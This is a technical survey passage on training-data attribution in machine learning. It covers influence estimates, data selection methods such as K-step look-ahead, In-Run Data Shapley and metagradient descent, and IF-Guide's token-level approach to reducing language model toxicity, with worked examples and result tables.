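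Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, directly changed how a component developed instead of changing the data. They studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, as the loss fell steeply, some of its attention heads suddenly began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

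The order of these changes suggests that the attention pattern supports grammatical ability, but both could have another cause. Disabling the heads in the finished model wouldn't settle the question. Other components may have come to depend on them, so the damage could make the heads look more important than they are. It also wouldn't show whether the model needed those heads in order to learn grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

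new loss = original loss + λ × total attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises the attention pattern and a negative one encourages it.

| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty throughout | The jumps in the attention pattern and in grammatical ability did not occur |
| Encouragement throughout | The model improved sooner but was worse later |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps only | The model was better than normal after 100,000 steps, but the advantage faded with longer training |
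| Penalty removed at around step 6,000 | The model did worst of those with an early penalty |

The first result is stronger evidence than the order of events alone that the model needs the attention pattern to learn grammar. However, the penalty affects attention between related words in every head, whatever the model uses it for. As well as preventing specialised heads from forming, it may in other ways deprive the model of information it needs for grammar.

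The third result suggests that the attention pattern competes with another useful strategy. When the researchers penalised the pattern, the loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, well before it usually does. A component can therefore be necessary for one ability and still hold the model back if it develops too early. The experiment links the component to behaviour but doesn't identify the training sentences that formed it.

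### Other seeds and larger models

An explanation based on one attention head may not apply to another version of the model. Biderman and colleagues describe research that found similar mechanisms across checkpoints and model sizes, although the neurons involved changed considerably. In other work, the layer containing the attention heads most important for distinguishing word meanings varied with the random seed. A claim that certain data helps a model learn to copy may therefore generalise better than a claim about one particular head.

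Chen, Luo and Pan's results fit this view. In the smallest Pythia model, texts selected for one induction head also affected the others, but affected unrelated heads much less. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened some induction heads and strengthened others, so a single head's score was a poor guide to the whole mechanism.

Patterns in the data also transferred between models of different sizes. Chen, Luo and Pan used a language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 texts that most influenced the smallest model and to write programs that generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16% at the end of the period studied. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, compared with 0.521 when the patterns came from the texts that most influenced that model.

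The evidence on random seeds is weaker. Chen, Luo and Pan report that their highest-ranked texts overlapped strongly across seeds, whereas *MathaMAGICal* found almost no agreement between block rankings from different runs. These results may not conflict, because Chen, Luo and Pan describe their check as a test of randomness in the attribution procedure, which may not include training new models from different initial weights. They also checked only the rankings, not the effects of retraining. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking with all five seeds they tried, and found broadly similar algorithms in networks with other depths and moduli. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues averaged their main results over three seeds, but across normally trained models they found no correlation between the strength of the attention pattern and the models' abilities.

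There is much less causal evidence for larger language models. Chen, Luo and Pan also applied their method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The highest-ranked texts contained more abstract repetition, such as tables and phrases that followed a template, but retraining the models to test the effect of these texts would have taken too much computation.

A component's connection to a behaviour can also change during training. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that in-context learning is sometimes present only early in training, and that language models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have stored it in their weights. Data that helps induction heads form sooner may therefore have little effect on how the finished model performs that task.

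## Using influence estimates to choose training data

Data selection is both a practical use of influence estimates and a test of them. Researchers keep the examples whose scores suggest they help most, drop the rest, and check whether the model improves. Unlike pruning by gradient length, this method selects data for a particular purpose, represented by a set of validation examples.

Choosing training data is in one way a harder test of influence estimates than the LDS, because keeping half the data is a much bigger change than deleting a random 1%, and picking the highest scores favours examples whose scores are too high by mistake. But it can also be easier to pass, since removing corrupted text that any filter would have caught may be enough to improve the model. The result therefore depends heavily on what researchers compare the selected data with.

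### Choosing data before or during training

Offline selection takes two training runs. The first uses all the data and provides the scores, and the second starts from scratch on the chosen subset. Online selection takes one run and uses the current model to score new candidates at every step.

Deng and colleagues treat both as versions of one procedure, K-step look-ahead. At each step, it draws a random batch of candidates, estimates how much each would lower the validation loss K steps later, and trains on the best ones. The score is

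score(i) = g(v) · (shift K steps later from leaving out i)

where g(v) is the gradient of the validation loss. With K = 0, only the immediate effect counts. With K equal to the number of steps remaining, the score covers the rest of training. That would take too much computation during a run, so offline selection approximates it using a completed one.

The choice of K can change which example scores higher. For example, the model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 is trained by SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, and the validation gradient is (1, 0.5). One candidate has gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). At K = 0, they score 0.10 and 0.05. At K = 10, the first score has shrunk to 0.035 because ten steps of later training correct the steep direction, while the second is still almost 0.05.

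A longer horizon captures more of what happens to an example's effect, but it also gives the errors of the linear approximation more steps to build up, as Deng and colleagues' error analysis showed. A shorter horizon can therefore lead to a better choice of data. On MNIST, they tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³, and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 steps was the longest they tried, an even longer horizon might work better at the lowest rate.

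One experiment compared selection methods that kept 32 of every 64 candidate examples, using two small networks trained on MNIST. Online selection with AdamW-influence had a lower error rate than online selection with the SGD formula, and matched or beat offline selection.

The results were similar for Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on 1% of the Tulu 3 instruction dataset. The target was a question-answering task, and online selection used only 16 validation examples to represent it. K was 2. The table gives perplexity on the task's test set, where lower is better.

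| Selection method | All parameters, half kept | All parameters, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD formula, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence did best in every column, although its lead over the offline version was smaller than the reported margins of error when both kept 80% of the data. Deng and colleagues attribute the lead to the shorter horizon. But the lead could also arise because online selection scores each example for the model about to train on it, whereas offline scores come from an earlier run on different data. The MNIST comparison is better evidence for the horizon explanation because it changes only the horizon, K. Deng and colleagues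 expect offline selection to remain competitive in short runs or at low learning rates.

None of these comparisons includes random selection or training on all the data, so they show which method chose better but not whether choosing was worthwhile. The online methods did better when they kept half the candidates than when they kept 80%, which hints that it was. However, keeping fewer candidates also made the batches smaller, which can itself affect training.

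### Dividing up the credit at each step

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's achievement among its members. To calculate it, we add the members one at a time, credit each with the improvement it brings, and average over every possible order. When the members are training examples, this would normally mean retraining the model on an enormous number of subsets.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining by assigning credit at each training step. The method divides a step's effect on validation loss among the examples in its minibatch, based on how the loss would have changed if the step had used only some of them. It then adds up each example's credits over the whole run. If calculated exactly, the credits for all examples add up to the total fall in validation loss.

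For example, suppose the bus model is at θ = 0, the validation example is a 6-minute delay, and the minibatch contains two more 6-minute delays. The gradients in a minibatch add up, and the learning rate is 0.25. Either example alone would move θ to 1.5 and lower the loss from 18 to 10.125. Both together move θ to 3 and lower the loss to 4.5. The first example added therefore lowers the loss by 7.875 and the second by 5.625. Averaging over the two possible orders credits each example with 6.75.

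Larger minibatches have too many possible orders, so Wang, Mittal and colleagues use two approximations. The first-order version is the gradient product from TracIn, calculated at every step instead of at a few checkpoints. It gives each example in the bus model a credit of 9, which is too high because it ignores their redundancy. The second-order version corrects this using the Hessian of the validation loss, H(v):

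credit ≈ η × g(v) · g(i) − (η²/2) × g(i) · H(v) (sum of the minibatch's gradients)

This gives 6.75, which is exact because the bus model's loss is quadratic. But the correction covers only examples in the same minibatch. Like TracIn and look-ahead with K = 0, the method also ignores how later steps change an example's effect.

Calculating a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower. In a simple layer, though, an example's gradient depends only on two short vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, calculating it this way takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of about a million, and ordinary training already produces all four vectors. The first-order version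 therefore ran almost as fast as normal training, while the second-order version took about twice as long. Both versions need the validation data before training starts.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile and scored the texts against the Pile's validation set. About 16% had negative second-order scores, meaning they raised the validation loss. After the researchers removed these texts and retrained, GPT-2 reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions also sped up training, but slightly less.

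That saving doesn't account for the run that produced the scores. If the scoring run uses as much compute as an ordinary one and every later run uses 25% less, it takes four later runs to recover the compute used for scoring. With the second-order version, it would take eight. Filtering therefore reduces total compute only if developers reuse the cleaned data.

These scores also used the SGD formula as a stand-in for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam that kept about 95% of normal training speed on GPT-2. For single Adam steps, its scores correlated with the actual effects at above 0.99, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula.

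They then used it to delete data from 5,000 film-review sentences before retraining a small language model to recognise positive and negative opinions.

| Share deleted | Lowest scores deleted | Random deletion | Highest scores deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 85.6% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 85.0% |

The order is right in every row, but the differences are small. In the middle row, the first two columns differ by about three of the 872 test sentences. The comparison also leaves out a model trained on all 5,000 sentences, so it doesn't show whether deleting any of them helped.

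### Adjusting a whole dataset with metagradients

All of these methods make a large change on the basis of scores that describe small ones. Engstrom and colleagues instead change the dataset gradually and recalculate the effects after each change. Their method, metagradient descent, gives every example a count, which is the number of times it appears in the training set. It starts from a random selection and repeats these steps:

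1. Train on the current dataset.
2. Use metagradients to estimate whether slightly more weight on each example would raise or lower the loss on a set of target examples.
3. Choose a random fraction of the examples. Add one copy of each that would lower the loss, and remove one copy of each that would raise it.

DataComp-small is a competition in which entrants choose from a fixed pool of internet data to train CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The organisers fix the training procedure and average the results over 38 benchmarks. Metagradient descent beat the previous best entry, EcoDatum, by about as much as EcoDatum beat training on the whole pool, and it overtook EcoDatum after only a few rounds of optimization. The target examples used to choose the data included ImageNet's training images and came from the same tasks as some of the benchmarks, so the result is evidence that the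 method can optimize for known tests, but not that it finds generally better data.

They also selected instruction data for Gemma-2B and compared this with training on all the data and with LESS, an earlier gradient-based selection method. MMLU tests general knowledge and BBH tests reasoning.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
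| Selected by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gains over training on all the data are modest, at 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points, and Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting. The method was adjusting 270,679 counts to reduce the loss on a handful of target examples. Each round requires a training run and a backward sweep through it. The table compares the quality of the final models but omits the computation each method needed to choose its data.

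### Why deleting toxic documents did little

A selection method can also fail because it scores the wrong unit of data. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models less toxic by finding the training text responsible. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, used influence functions to find the documents that most increased the probability of a set of toxic sentences, then deleted those documents and retrained the model.

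Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity worsened by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so the rest of a document can mask a short toxic passage. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains ten toxic tokens that score 5 each and 990 other tokens that score −0.04 each. Its total is 10.4. A harmless document of the same length that scores 0.02 on every token totals 20, so it would be removed first. Deleting the toxic document would also discard 990 useful tokens. Coalson and colleagues found that documents with high scores often contained many common words and punctuation marks unrelated to toxicity.

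IF-Guide scores individual tokens and subtracts each token's influence on non-toxic sentences, which largely cancels out the common words. Picking the highest-scoring tokens was still ineffective, so IF-Guide starts with documents that contain many tokens in the top 1% and have a high total score for those tokens. It takes these tokens and their immediate neighbours until it has selected 2% of all training tokens.

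It leaves the selected tokens in the data but reverses their effect on training:

new loss = loss on other tokens − λ × loss on selected tokens

Coalson and colleagues used λ = 1, so each training step made the selected tokens less likely in their context instead of more likely. They report that this made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did, and up to three times less toxic than methods such as DPO.

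The two headline results differ in both the unit (documents or tokens) and the treatment. Deletion lowers a token's weight from 1 to 0, whereas the new loss lowers it to −1, so the model learns to avoid the token. The much larger effect therefore doesn't come only from using a smaller unit. Deleting or ignoring the same 2% of tokens would help separate the effect of the unit from that of the treatment. The result shows that influence estimates can guide a useful change even when deleting the top-ranked documents achieves little.

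A smaller model can be used to find the tokens. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one H100 processor with Llama-3.2-1B, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some other changes that reduced computation. The tokens selected with the smaller model also worked for larger models.

### From rankings to reusable rules

Matlin and colleagues argue that influence rankings are less valuable than an explanation of what the influential data have in common. A ranking applies to the run that produced it, but a shared property, such as a certain way of explaining a procedure, could become a rule for choosing new data. A simple classifier could then apply the rule without calculating gradients.

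An example's influence can change during training, so the examples that helped most in the past may not be the best to use next. Once a model has learned basic arithmetic, more simple sums may add little, while word problems that were too hard before may start to help. Wang, Mittal and colleagues saw a similar change when they measured how different kinds of text affected GPT-2's loss on a mathematical text. General web pages helped during the first few steps, then hurt, and finally had almost no effect. Matlin and colleagues therefore define an example's future value relative to the current model, the other data in the mixture and the amount of training left.

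The best choice of data also depends on how much of it is available. Matlin and colleagues cite studies in which carefully filtered text was better at first, but unfiltered text overtook it once the model had trained on the filtered text too many times. A score from the first pass through the data wouldn't predict this reversal.

They propose a test of attribution in which failure would count against their own position. In their example, researchers use attribution on one collection of text to find a promising property and turn it into a selection rule. They then apply the rule to a separate collection and train a new billion-parameter model on the 10 billion tokens selected. They compare the rule with selection methods that need less compute, such as quality classifiers, similarity to target texts and perplexity under a small model.

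Every method gets the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rule. If attribution used 40 units and a classifier used 5, the classifier's model would get the 35-unit difference for extra training or to try other data mixtures. Attribution passes if its rule beats the best competitor on new tasks, with at least three training runs per method, without noticeably harming other abilities. If it fails for two different target abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that model size.

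They report no experiments of their own and don't identify any study that has passed. Some systems that select data by influence have improved models at equal compute, but the work on them hasn't established which property of the data was responsible. There is also still no evidence that a rule learned from one run improves the next. IF-Guide comes closer than most because its token choices worked across model sizes. But those models all trained on the same collection of text, and nobody has checked whether a toxicity classifier that needs little compute would do as well once the compute for the influence calculations is counted.
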